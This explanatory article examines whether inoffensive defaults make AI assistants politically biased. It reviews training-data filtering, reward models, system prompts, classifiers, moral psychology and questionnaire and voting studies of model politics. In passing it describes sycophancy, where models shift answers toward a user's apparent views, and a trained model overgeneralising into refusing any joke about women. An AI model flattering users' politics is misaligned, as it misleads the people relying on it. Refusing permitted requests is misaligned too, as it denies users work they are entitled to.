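# Whether inoffensive defaults make AI assistants politically biased

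## How an assistant gets its defaults, and what political bias can mean

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. Each is built on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from an enormous amount of text how passages tend to continue. A model that has learned only this is called a base model, and it will continue a racist pamphlet as readily as a recipe. Companies therefore train the model further and add other software around it, partly to avoid upsetting people who didn't ask for upsetting content. The resulting assistant has an inoffensive default, which means that it avoids content people may find harmful or offensive unless someone instructs it otherwise.

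People disagree about whether an inoffensive default can be politically neutral. Critics on the right say it builds in the left's sensibilities. Others complain that it silences the minorities it should protect, or that it leads assistants to treat settled matters as two-sided. Judging any of these complaints requires knowing where the default comes from and what the critic means by bias.

Both companies publish documents describing how they want their assistants to behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* defines default behaviours as what Claude does "absent specific instructions". A user can turn swearing on, for example, and a business that runs a debate-practice app can turn off the balanced treatment of controversial topics. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which covers ChatGPT, gives each rule a level of authority. A hint is enough to override a "guideline", so a user who asks for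 a realistic pirate also gets swearing. Overriding a "user" rule takes an explicit instruction, and nobody outside OpenAI can override a "root" rule. OpenAI last revised the *Model Spec* on 18 August 2026, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe changes that mainly concern teenagers, false premises in questions and candour about what the model can do.

OpenAI puts its ban on gratuitous abuse at the user level, so a short, balding professor who asks for a roast should get one. It puts its ban on hateful content about groups protected on the basis of race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and so on at the root level, where no instruction can remove it. Part of what users experience as an inoffensive default is therefore not strictly a default.

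### Two jokes on their way through the system

Researchers often test assistants with mirrored requests, which are identical except for the political side or group named, such as "Tell me a joke about men" and "Tell me a joke about women." An assistant might tell both jokes, refuse both, or tell one and refuse the other. It might also offer a sharp joke in one case and a feeble pun in the other. Companies can influence the outcome at several points. OpenAI says its alignment work on GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, extended from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading of answers late in training.

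**Training text.** A base model can learn only from the text that a company selects. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company trained Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the public web archive Common Crawl, its own web crawler, commercial partners and other sources, filtered "for quality and safety". *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), a paper on cleaning such collections, divides filters for toxic text into three kinds: those that drop whole web addresses, those that drop documents containing listed words, and those that drop whatever a classifier scores as toxic. OpenAI excludes websites known for harmful material and runs safety classifiers over what remains (OpenAI, 2025).

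Word lists are the crudest of these tools. The makers of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of web text, removed every document that contained a word from a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that the list was first made to keep bad words out of a search engine's autocompletions, and that it includes the word "sex". The filter could therefore remove documents about sex education as well as pornography.

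A model can already start to treat jokes about women and jokes about men differently at this stage. If web pages with jokes about women contain more listed words, or are more often on excluded sites, the base model will be trained on fewer of them. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) examines this kind of side effect by counting what share of the mentions of particular people and things each filter removes. The difference could also arise without filtering, because people have written different jokes about the two sexes. OpenAI also trained Astra partly on text generated by its earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If one of those models tended to refuse jokes about women, Astra may have picked up some of that tendency from the text.

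**Post-training.** This is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, using example answers and judgements of which answers are better. Engineers call the result an instruct model. The company first writes guidelines. The model learns to imitate example answers that fit them, and then it produces pairs of answers to the same request, from which a rater picks the better one. The rater can be a person or another model. These choices are the preference data, and from them a reward model learns to give any answer a score. In the usual method, engineers fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

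$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Further training then adjusts the assistant towards answers that score well. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in this work, both to generate training text and to rank responses.

The written rules don't distinguish between the two jokes. OpenAI lists gender as a protected characteristic without specifying which gender, and its worked examples include refusals to write a flat-share advertisement that excludes white people and to list reasons for putting Christians in camps. Anthropic does not want Claude to write "highly discriminatory jokes", whoever the target is. But somebody has to decide when teasing becomes demeaning. Suppose that raters compare a joke with a polite refusal, and that 70% prefer the joke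 when it is about men, while only 45% prefer an equally sharp one about women. By the formula, the joke about men scores 0.85 above the refusal and the joke about women 0.20 below it. Training that pushes hard towards the higher score can produce an assistant that tells nearly every joke it is asked for about men and almost none about women, although the shares of raters who preferred each joke differed by only 25 percentage points. The raters may have had good reasons for treating the jokes differently, and whether such judgements favour the left is a separate dispute.

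Post-training can also produce unintended behavior even when the raters are perfectly balanced. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations. A model trained on many refusals of sexist jokes might learn to refuse any request that contains the words "joke" and "women".

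**The system prompt.** Before the user's first message, the model receives standing instructions called the system prompt. Anthropic's *System Prompts* says that the company's own prompt applies in its website and mobile apps but not in the API, which developers use to access a model without the consumer app's instructions and filters. The same model can therefore treat the pair of jokes differently in the two settings. Some of the instructions concern manners, such as the one in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that tells Claude never to curse unless the person asks for it or curses a lot.

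An older prompt, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted when Anthropic released Claude 3, bears directly on the jokes. According to the prompt, Claude does not engage in stereotyping, "including the negative stereotyping of majority groups" (Willison, 2024). Men are not a majority, strictly speaking, but the phrase is presumably there to keep the model from applying the ban only to groups that people usually think of as vulnerable. A prompt can also set the tone on a political subject. In a passage from August 2026 that Willison reproduces, Anthropic tells Claude Opus 5 to describe certain export controls fairly and leave out personal opinions.

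A **moderation classifier** is a separate model that scores text for toxicity, hate or similar categories and can block it. It may read the request or the finished answer. OpenAI has also added classifiers to GPT-5.6 that monitor the model's output as it is generated and can interrupt it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that redirect queries on some topics to a less capable model. Its apps can also send the model a reminder when a classifier is triggered, and one type of reminder concerns ethics. Both companies discuss these newer safeguards mostly in connection with cybersecurity, so they show how classifiers can intervene but little about how they affect humour. If a toxicity classifier blocks anything above 0.80 and gives the joke about women 0.82 and the joke about men 0.76, the user sees only the joke about men and an error message in place of the other, even though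 the model wrote both. The effect on users therefore depends heavily on the false positive rate, which is the share of acceptable texts that a classifier wrongly flags, and on whose texts those are.

A user who gets a joke for one request and a refusal for the other cannot tell from the responses which stage caused the difference. Researchers can narrow it down by testing through the API, which removes the consumer app's prompt. If the company has released both a base model and its instruct model, they can also give the same two requests to each and see what changed between them.

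### Four meanings of political bias

In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate and the truth. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that "political bias" usually means a deviation from neutrality, which has no agreed definition, so there is no equivalent truth to measure against. According to the paper, political scientists avoid the phrase for that reason. But AI researchers use it routinely, and they measure the deviation from at least four different baselines.

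One standard for bias is public opinion, by which a model is biased if its positions differ from the public's. Researchers who use this standard usually need a forced choice, a question format that makes the model pick one option, such as agree or disagree, so that they can compare its answers with survey responses. They also have to decide which public to compare the model with.

Measuring unequal treatment of mirrored requests doesn't require a survey, because the two answers can be compared with each other. An assistant is even-handed if it answers both requests with similar depth, engagement and quality. True mirror images are hard to find, however. Essays for higher and lower taxes make a fair pair, but essays for a round and a flat Earth do not, because only one of those claims is true. Many studies also score slant, the degree to which readers or a grading model judge that an answer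 favours one political side.

Political bias can also mean departing from the evidence to suit a side. On this view, an assistant that reports the facts is unbiased, even when those facts are unwelcome to one party. OpenAI's rules apply this standard to factual questions, where the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should generally give context and take no stance, although it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. OpenAI has to decide which questions belong in which group.

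Finally, caution can burden some groups of users more than others. Refusals, lectures and blocked messages take up people's time and sometimes stop them from saying what they want to say. A filter that blocks a slur no matter who writes it applies the same rule to everyone, but it will affect members of the targeted group who use the word among themselves far more than people who never type it.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose 40% of a country's adults doubt that humans are warming the climate. An assistant that tells everyone humans are warming it agrees with the evidence but gives those adults' opinion no weight. If it instead says that opinions are divided, it reflects the public accurately but misstates the science.

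*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and his argument that no institution can have all three. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible because any set of institutions helps some ways of life spread and lets others decline. Mirrored requests test something close to neutrality of procedure, while counting who is affected by refusals tests neutrality of effect, so there is no reason to expect their results to agree.

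Working definitions still tend to combine these standards. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) defines neutrality simply as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. For *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of two online encyclopaedias, researchers gave their grading models eight requirements, including presenting significant viewpoints proportionally, not taking sides and not exaggerating fringe views. Proportional treatment requires a measure, and OpenAI gives its assistant two, telling it to allot attention to views according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". In the climate example, acceptance and evidential support call for different amounts of attention.

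### Left and right

In most of these studies, "left" means close to the Democratic Party or to Americans who call themselves liberal, and "right" means close to Republicans or conservatives. Some questionnaires separate economic from social questions. Others combine everything, including views on taxes and transgender athletes, into a single score.

The American left-right scale fits other countries poorly because their parties combine positions differently. Supporting compulsory public health insurance marks a speaker as left-wing in the United States, but Germany's main centre-right party supports it. The word "liberal" suggests the left in the United States and a free-market party in Germany. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) avoided the American scale by using the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice tool that compares a person's answers with the parties' stated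 positions. "Left" then means agreement with particular German parties, which is clearer but no more universal. They also compared prompts in different languages, a sensible precaution because a model has learned each language from different writers with different politics.

### Other causes of a political lean

If a study finds that an assistant leans left, inoffensive defaults are one possible explanation. If it is correct, the lean should be largest on topics where an answer could hurt a group, such as race, religion or immigration, and small on tariffs or interest rates. The lean should also appear or grow when a company trains the assistant to avoid harm and filters for harmful content, and shrink when an instruction turns off the default. Four rival explanations imply different patterns.

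The training text may itself lean politically. OpenAI lists academic repositories, government resources and community sites among the main sources it crawled for Astra, and reports strong coverage of English. The people who write such material are not a random sample of any electorate. Any lean in the text should already be present in the base model, and it could extend to subjects that offend hardly anyone.

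Training for accuracy can also look like partisanship. Where the evidence supports a claim that one party makes more often, an accurate assistant will agree with that party. But if accuracy explains the lean, the assistant should also disagree with parts of the left where the evidence is against them, as on the safety of genetically modified food, and the lean should weaken on questions of pure value.

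Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards the views the user seems to hold. The wording of a question can be enough to cause this, so a researcher who writes test questions in academic language may get answers that reflect the politics common in university seminars. Researchers can check for this by having the user state different political views and seeing whether the answer changes.

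Deliberate steering, the explanation that worries people most, can come from the company that makes the model, a government with influence over that company, or a developer who builds on the API. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI says the assistant should comply, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. Steering should show up as differences between companies' assistants despite similar training text, or as a sudden change after someone edits a prompt.

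These causes are hard to separate in post-training because a single set of judgements can reflect several of them. A rater may prefer an answer because it is accurate, courteous or in line with the rater's own politics, and the preference data usually include only which answer the rater chose.

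## The argument that avoiding harm and offence favours the left

The most direct case that inoffensive defaults favour the left comes from a researcher who approves of the result. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argued that a company cannot train a model to be harmless without also making it lean left. Harmlessness is one of three aims that developers commonly set for an assistant, along with helpfulness and honesty. In practice it means training against hate speech, harassment and content that excludes people. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

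1. Training for harmlessness teaches a model to give great weight to preventing harm and treating people fairly.
2. People on the left give harm and fairness more weight, relative to other moral concerns, than people on the right do.
3. Companies' guidelines do not ask models to honour loyalty, authority or sanctity, which matter more to the right.
4. A harmless model must therefore lean left.

Hagendorff argues that honesty training also moves models to the left, because the far right more often rejects expert consensus on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. He concludes that researchers who treat this lean as a defect undermine the effort to give models good values, since a truly neutral model would have to be indifferent to harm. A conservative could accept his premises and still conclude that companies should rewrite their guidelines.

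### Moral foundations theory

Hagendorff bases his account of left and right partly on moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Brian Nosek developed in the 2000s. According to the theory, people judge right and wrong largely by intuition, and their intuitions fall into a few kinds, called foundations. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity or purity, which covers disgust at degrading and unnatural acts. Later versions add liberty.

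Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When Morality Opposes Justice*, proposed as a first approximation that liberals value virtues based on care and fairness, while conservatives value virtues based on all five moral foundations. Justice would then make up half of a liberal's moral world and a fifth of a conservative's. These fractions illustrate the idea, but they come from counting foundations and aren't measurements. In this account, conservatives also care about harm but have more considerations to weigh against it.

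Researchers usually measure the foundations with a questionnaire that Graham, Nosek and colleagues introduced in *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011). *Understanding Libertarian Morality* gives sample items from its two parts. In one part, respondents say how relevant various considerations, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, are to deciding whether something is wrong. In the other, they say how much they agree with statements, for example that some acts are wrong because they are unnatural. Researchers then compare each respondent's score on each foundation with their position between left and right. Across the four studies in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), liberals consistently relied on care and fairness more than on the other three foundations, and conservatives relied on the five more equally.

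This broad pattern has held up better than the theory built on it. *Moral foundations and political orientation*, by Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, pooled the studies that had used the questionnaire. According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, it found some basic moral differences between liberals and conservatives, but they were less clear-cut than earlier work had claimed and harder to generalise across countries. The evidence for dividing morality into five foundations is weaker still. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) tested that division on large samples and found that it fitted the answers poorly. Its replacement model kept care and fairness but split the other three foundations into five, separating loyalty to clan from loyalty to country. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, which concerns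 the Dutch translation, cites one project that could not reproduce the five factors across 27 countries and another that found them stable across cultures.

The evidence for differences in language has replicated least well. The 2009 paper reported that liberal and conservative pastors mostly used different moral vocabulary in their sermons. Frimer (2019), in *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages*, repeated the analysis twice in religious settings and extended it to politics, the media and organisations. The average success rate was 30%, and the effects were 38 times smaller than in the 2009 paper. This weakens the expectation that language models will absorb these moral differences from text.

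Hagendorff's argument requires only a coarse split between care and fairness and the remaining foundations, which seems to hold in the United States. But political differences are larger on the remaining foundations. *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, by Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, found that in a sample of about 900 Americans, conservatism correlated at −0.32 with the combined score for care and fairness and at 0.56 with that for loyalty, authority and purity. Squaring these correlations shows that political self-description accounts for about a tenth of the variation in concern for care and fairness and nearly a third of the variation in concern for the other three. So the argument depends less on the left's greater concern about harm than on companies leaving out loyalty, authority and purity, which the right also cares about.

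### Different victims instead of different values

Womick and colleagues use the moral foundations questionnaire but reject the theory behind it in favour of the theory of dyadic morality, proposed by the psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein. According to Gray and Schein, everyone judges an act by comparing it with a single template, in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim, and the act seems more immoral the more closely it seems to match. People with the same moral psychology can then disagree because they make different assumptions about who is vulnerable.

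Womick and colleagues measured those assumptions by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable twelve people and things were to harm, mistreatment and victimisation. The ratings fell into four clusters. A negative correlation in the table means conservatives gave lower ratings than liberals.

| Cluster | What participants rated | Average rating | Correlation with conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|
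| The Environment | Rainforests, coral reefs, the Earth | 4.06 | −0.36 |
| The Othered | Undocumented immigrants, Muslims, transgender people | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| The Powerful | Authorities, state troopers, corporate leaders | 2.45 | 0.29 |
| The Divine | God, Jesus, the Bible | 1.78 | 0.26 |

Liberals saw a much wider gap between the vulnerable and the invulnerable than conservatives did. But in PsyPost's *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, Womick says that extreme liberals and extreme conservatives both viewed transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and CEOs.

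Womick and colleagues tested whether people really see sacred objects as possible victims. If people don't, Gray and Schein's theory may succeed only by stretching the word "harm". Counting a burnt Bible as a victim would make concern for sanctity a concern about harm by definition. Participants gave the Bible and the American flag an average vulnerability rating of 2.38, compared with 4.60 for babies and young children and 1.36 for a frying pan and a block of concrete. Conservatives gave the sacred objects higher ratings than liberals did. The published version, *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026), reports that experimentally changing people's assumptions about vulnerability also changed their moral evaluations. It covers twelve studies, with more than 6,000 participants according to the University at Buffalo (2026). The participants in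 the earlier version were all in the United States, so the clusters may look different elsewhere.

If Haidt is right, the political lean comes from training only for care and fairness, and a company could restore the balance by adding loyalty or authority. If Gray is right, a rule against harm can already cover conservative concerns, and the lean comes from deciding whose harm counts. A company that worried mainly about harm to police officers, fetuses and churches could train a model that met the company's standard of harmlessness and leaned right.

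### What harmlessness training puts in and leaves out

Harmlessness training does encode concern for harm and fairness, as in OpenAI's ban on hateful content about protected groups. But the defaults also enforce propriety. ChatGPT and Claude don't swear unless someone asks them to, and companies restrict sexual content and advice about illegal drugs. Many conservatives would choose the same rules. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* suggests that liberals and conservatives share the idea of defilement but apply it to different acts, with conservatives more likely to see it in sex and liberals in pollution. A default against explicit sex fits the conservative version. The company may justify it as a way to protect children, with no thought of sanctity, but the user gets the same refusal either way.

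Hagendorff is right that the guidelines don't tell models to honour tradition, country or religious authority. OpenAI's ranking of instructions does require models to defer to OpenAI and the developers who build on them, but that isn't what conservatives mean by respect for authority.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found a matching gap in models' moral judgments. Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the act in each of 116 short scenes was, from 0 to 4, and compared their answers with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. In one scene about care, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway. In one about loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly the company did last year. The models ranked the foundations in broadly the same order as people did, but on average they judged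 violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. For most companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the human answers.

Hagendorff would expect this pattern, but harmlessness training may not be the cause, since Kirgis could not tell which stage of training produced it. The gap was widest on loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty scenes often set loyalty against honesty, which companies train for directly. The employee in the example, for instance, is disloyal by being candid. Another result counts against Hagendorff's argument. Models that were strict about care also tended to be strict about sanctity and authority. Kirgis thinks this is probably because companies are anxious to avoid every kind of toxic output. If that explanation is correct, harmlessness training strengthens some conservative judgements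 as well as the liberal ones. The evidence is thin because it comes from a small set of models that are now at least a year old.

### From avoiding harm to taking a side

Even if a model's only goal were to prevent harm, that goal wouldn't determine how to count different harms. What the model should say about abortion depends on whether a fetus can be a victim, and Womick and colleagues found that conservatives rated a four-week-old fetus as more vulnerable than liberals did. On policing, the possible victims include people whom officers mistreat, people whom criminals attack when there are too few officers, and the officers themselves. A tax rise may pay for one person's medical care and cause another to lose a job.

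*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the political effect of avoiding harm depends on how harm is understood. The researchers gave twelve models a moral profile, written as answers to a moral questionnaire, and then had them take the Political Compass, a 62-statement test that places people on an economic axis and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. Models that endorsed care came out 5.8 points further to the economic left, and 3.7 points more socially libertarian, than the same models when they rejected it. Endorsing fairness had a similar effect, while endorsing loyalty, authority or purity moved the models 4.8 to 6.8 points towards social authoritarianism. These results support Hagendorff, but the result for utilitarianism does not. Utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should maximise overall welfare, is surely also a way of taking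 harm seriously, yet endorsing it moved the models 2.4 points to the economic right and 2.0 points towards authoritarianism.

The size of the shift for care is also misleading, because it compares a model that endorses compassion with one that rejects it, and companies are not choosing between those two. The models may have been reproducing a stereotype of how caring people vote. *Political Bias in LLMs* reports that when models role-play conservatives, their answers to the moral foundations questionnaire match those of real conservatives especially badly.

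Agreement with left-wing principles may not extend to left-wing policies. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested 66 models and found that they sided with Switzerland's centre-left on a voting-advice questionnaire but moved to the centre on the country's actual referendums, which involve concrete trade-offs and counterarguments.

Hagendorff tries to connect harm avoidance to left-wing policy using the record of governments. He cites research that associates left-of-centre governments with lower inequality and, in the United States, liberal government with longer lives and Republican dominance with higher carbon emissions. These are correlations between places that differ in wealth, industry and much else, and he calls some of them tentative. Even if all of them were causal, they would show only that left-wing governments do less harm on average and by certain measures,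 not that a harmless assistant must lean left. Harmlessness training is also mostly about harm that an answer could do directly, such as humiliating the reader or helping with a crime, so an assistant can decline to write slurs without having any view on military spending.

A report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, had already rejected the idea that the leftward lean is inevitable, because a small amount of cheap additional training can move a model in either direction. Hagendorff could answer that a model moved to the right would no longer be harmless. But unless he has a measure of harmlessness that doesn't refer to politics, that answer makes his conclusion true by definition.

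### The version that survives

A narrower argument, which concerns speech more than policy, is stronger. Some ordinary political opinions include an unwelcome statement about a group of people, and in current Western disputes those opinions are more often conservative. *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom* gives two examples. The statement that biology determines gender may encourage discrimination against transgender people, whereas the statement that identity determines gender seems to carry no comparable risk for a vulnerable group. A rater who is trying only to protect vulnerable people will mark down the first statement more often. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports a similar explanation from the researcher Rettenberger, whose team found that models agreed more with left-wing German parties. Rettenberger had expected this because companies train models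 to be as uncontroversial as possible and right-leaning views are often more contentious.

The strength of this effect depends on the raters and the rules. Liberal raters should produce a stronger effect than conservative ones, because they see a wider gap between vulnerable and invulnerable groups. OpenAI's written rule should produce a weaker one, because it protects every race, religion and gender alike, much as conservatives tend to treat everyone as roughly equally vulnerable. Raters who applied the rule literally would also mark down the claim that men are violent by nature. The effect would weaken further if the left's slogans became the ones that insulted people.

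If the argument is right, training for harmlessness alone should move a model to the left. Comparing a base model with the finished assistant is not enough to test this, because post-training also teaches helpfulness, honesty and a writing style, any of which could also shift the model's politics.

Any lean that comes from inoffensive defaults, including this one, should be largest on identity and morality and small on economics. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues is a reason for caution, because endorsing care moved their models further on the economic axis than on the social one. If assistants show the same pattern in ordinary use, a general sympathy for the badly off would explain it better than reluctance to give offence.

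Finally, if the argument is right, assistants should refuse or soften a joke or critical essay more often when its target is a group that liberals consider especially vulnerable than when the same request targets another group. If an assistant refused jokes about Muslims as often as jokes about Christians, that would count against the argument, even if it chose left-wing answers on every questionnaire.

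## Questionnaires, votes and forced choices

Most claims that AI assistants lean left come from questionnaires. A researcher asks a model a fixed list of forced-choice questions and converts its answers into a position on a political scale. This overrides the inoffensive default, because an assistant that would normally set out both sides of the abortion debate has to reply "support" or "oppose".

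The usual instrument is the Political Compass, the test that Yuan and colleagues gave their models. Its website keeps the scoring secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 sets of random answers and fitting a linear model to the scores that came back. On each axis, the score is

$$C = b + \sum_q w_{q,a_q}$$

where $b$ is a constant and $w_{q,a_q}$ is the number of points that the site gives for answer $a_q$ to statement $q$. Eighteen statements count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis, and one, about monopolies, towards neither. Moving from one extreme answer to the other changes the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47, on axes 20 points long.

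A model that answers at random has an expected score of zero on both axes, so it can look centrist. A single run typically lands about 2 points from zero on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social one. A score near the middle may therefore mean only that the model's answers depended little on the content of the statements, which is a particular concern with small models.

Large models rarely score near the middle. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models the Political Compass and two similar questionnaires, ten times each, and found 96.3% of models in the quadrant that the Political Compass labels left and libertarian. The libertarian label is misleading because it mostly reflects culturally progressive answers. Models' social scores on the Political Compass correlated strongly (0.72) with their scores for cultural progressivism,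 but hardly at all (0.03) with their scores for attitudes to authority on another of the questionnaires. The economic scores from all three questionnaires agreed closely, with correlations above 0.9, so the models lean left on economics as well as culture.

### Legislators, judges and voters

A Political Compass score doesn't show how a model compares with the public. The test's statements date from 2001, and a score of zero is not the average position in any country. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* avoids this problem by placing 43 models on the same scales as American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters.

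For the legislators, the researchers took 1,221 bills and resolutions on which Congress had voted since 2007 and told each model to vote as a member of the House of Representatives. They then ran W-NOMINATE, a standard method that places people who often vote alike close together. Its first dimension separates the two parties almost completely, and the models were spread across the gap between them. Political scientists usually interpret the second dimension as civil rights and social justice, and on it the models were more liberal than even most Democratic members. But the paper contradicts this in one sentence, which places most models well above the Republicans on the second dimension, which would be its conservative end.

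To compare the models with Supreme Court justices, the researchers described 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026 and asked each model which side it would take. They ranked 32 models, leaving out those that answered "Neither" in more than half of the cases. All 32 ranked to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, the court's moderate conservatives in this period. But the court decides many cases unanimously or nearly so, and by a simple count of agreements, most models sided about equally often with Democratic and Republican appointees.

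The comparison with voters gives a much clearer result. The researchers asked the models 46 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans, and told them to answer as a US voter. They placed people and models on one scale using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of answers that captures the most variation between respondents (here 32%). Strong Democrats averaged about −3 on this scale and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model had a negative score. The least liberal models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, were more liberal than the average woman in the survey and close to the average weak Democrat. The most liberal, which included GPT-4o, were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. Most answers stayed the same when the researchers removed the instruction to answer as a voter.

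The models probably look moderate compared with legislators because the description of a bill rarely makes clear which side is conservative. The researchers suggest this explanation, having found that the models' answers were consistent on the survey but scattered on bills and cases. Scattered votes put a model in the middle, just as random answers do on the Political Compass. The rankings support this explanation. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when compared with legislators and among the most liberal when compared with voters, while Phi 3.5 MoE was the reverse. If both exercises measured one general outlook, the models should have ranked in roughly the same order in both. The comparison with voters therefore deserves more weight than the one with legislators, and the civil-rights result deserves less weight than its size suggests.

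### Which issues carry the lean

The same researchers scored each model issue by issue, on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. About half of the positions were to the left of 0, and only about 3% to the right of 1. According to the paper, the leftward lean is concentrated in healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models fall between 0 and 1.

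The paper's scores for 39 models on the 2022 survey can also be compared with the median voter's position. The table's middle columns give positions on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Issue | Median voter | Median model | Models left of the average strong Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.39 | −0.21 | 35 of 39 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | 36 of 39 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 2 of 39 |
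| Policing | 0.43 | 0.12 | 16 of 39 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.02 | 32 of 39 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | 0.23 | 17 of 39 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4 of 39 |

On climate and immigration, the size of the lean depends on whether models are compared with strong Democrats or with the median voter. On climate, most models are to the left of strong Democrats, but the median voter is not far from strong Democrats, so the gap between models and the median voter is small. On immigration, only two models are to the left of strong Democrats, but another 20 are exactly level with them, far from the median voter. The lean on immigration is therefore weak only when models are compared with strong Democrats.

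This pattern mostly doesn't match what an offence-driven lean would produce. The largest gaps are on healthcare and government spending, where neither answer seems likely to insult anyone. On abortion and guns, the median model is about where the median voter is. Immigration fits the prediction, and policing fits it less strongly. The 2024 survey supports the prediction more, because most models were to the left of strong Democrats on questions that the paper labels cultural issues. The legislators' civil-rights dimension also supports it, though this may be weak evidence.

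Reluctance to give offence can't explain why models favour universal public health insurance. General sympathy for people who are badly off, which the experiment by Yuan and colleagues also pointed to, could explain this as well as the models' positions on welfare and immigration. That sympathy may still come from how companies train assistants, since the researchers' own comparison of three base models with their instruct versions traces most of the lean to post-training.

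The scores for single issues are fragile, though, because the 46 questions cover eight topics and each score depends on only a few answers. On healthcare, 32 of the 39 models have exactly the same score. The medians also don't show how much the models disagreed. Scores on abortion ranged from −0.69 to 1.94, so some models were far to the left of strong Democrats and others far to the right of strong Republicans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two models from Elon Musk's AI company, Grok 3 and Grok 4, were slightly to the right of strong Republicans on guns but to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare, so an average over all issues would describe neither position well.

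### European parliaments and voting advice

A short questionnaire also reflects its writers' choice of questions. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, avoided this by using every motion they could collect from three parliaments over several years: 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preambles often contain persuasive language, and told the models to vote for or against it. In the Spanish test the models could also abstain.

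In all three countries, the models' votes matched those of left-wing and green parties most often and those of the right, especially the far right, least often. Rates of agreement can mislead because a model that votes for nearly every motion will match whichever parties support the most motions. The researchers also placed the models on a map of the parties, using a regression that predicts experts' ratings of each party's economic and cultural positions from its votes. On the Dutch map, the models were on the centre-left economically. On culture, where a higher score means more traditional, they scored about 5 or 6, while the progressive parties scored 1 or 2. In Norway, the models were closer to the progressive parties on both axes.

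The Dutch result is the opposite of what we would expect if avoiding offence caused the lean. But erratic voting would probably pull a model towards the middle of this map too. The models were also small or old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the result may not apply to current assistants.

A further experiment by Chen and colleagues is more telling because it changed only the party named as a motion's proposer, so the content of the motions cannot explain the results. The researchers named every party in the parliament in turn and measured how much each model's support changed. If a model backs 60% of motions when no proposer is named and 55% when told that a certain party proposed them, that party's score is −5. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini became less supportive when the named party was on the right. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern, although Llama 2 tended to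 become more supportive whichever party was named. A model might have learned to associate right-wing parties with harm, or picked up a general hostility to them from its training text.

In February and March 2026, around the time of the Danish general election, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families on statements from Danish voting-advice tools. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* reports that all the models came out at the centre or left of it, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

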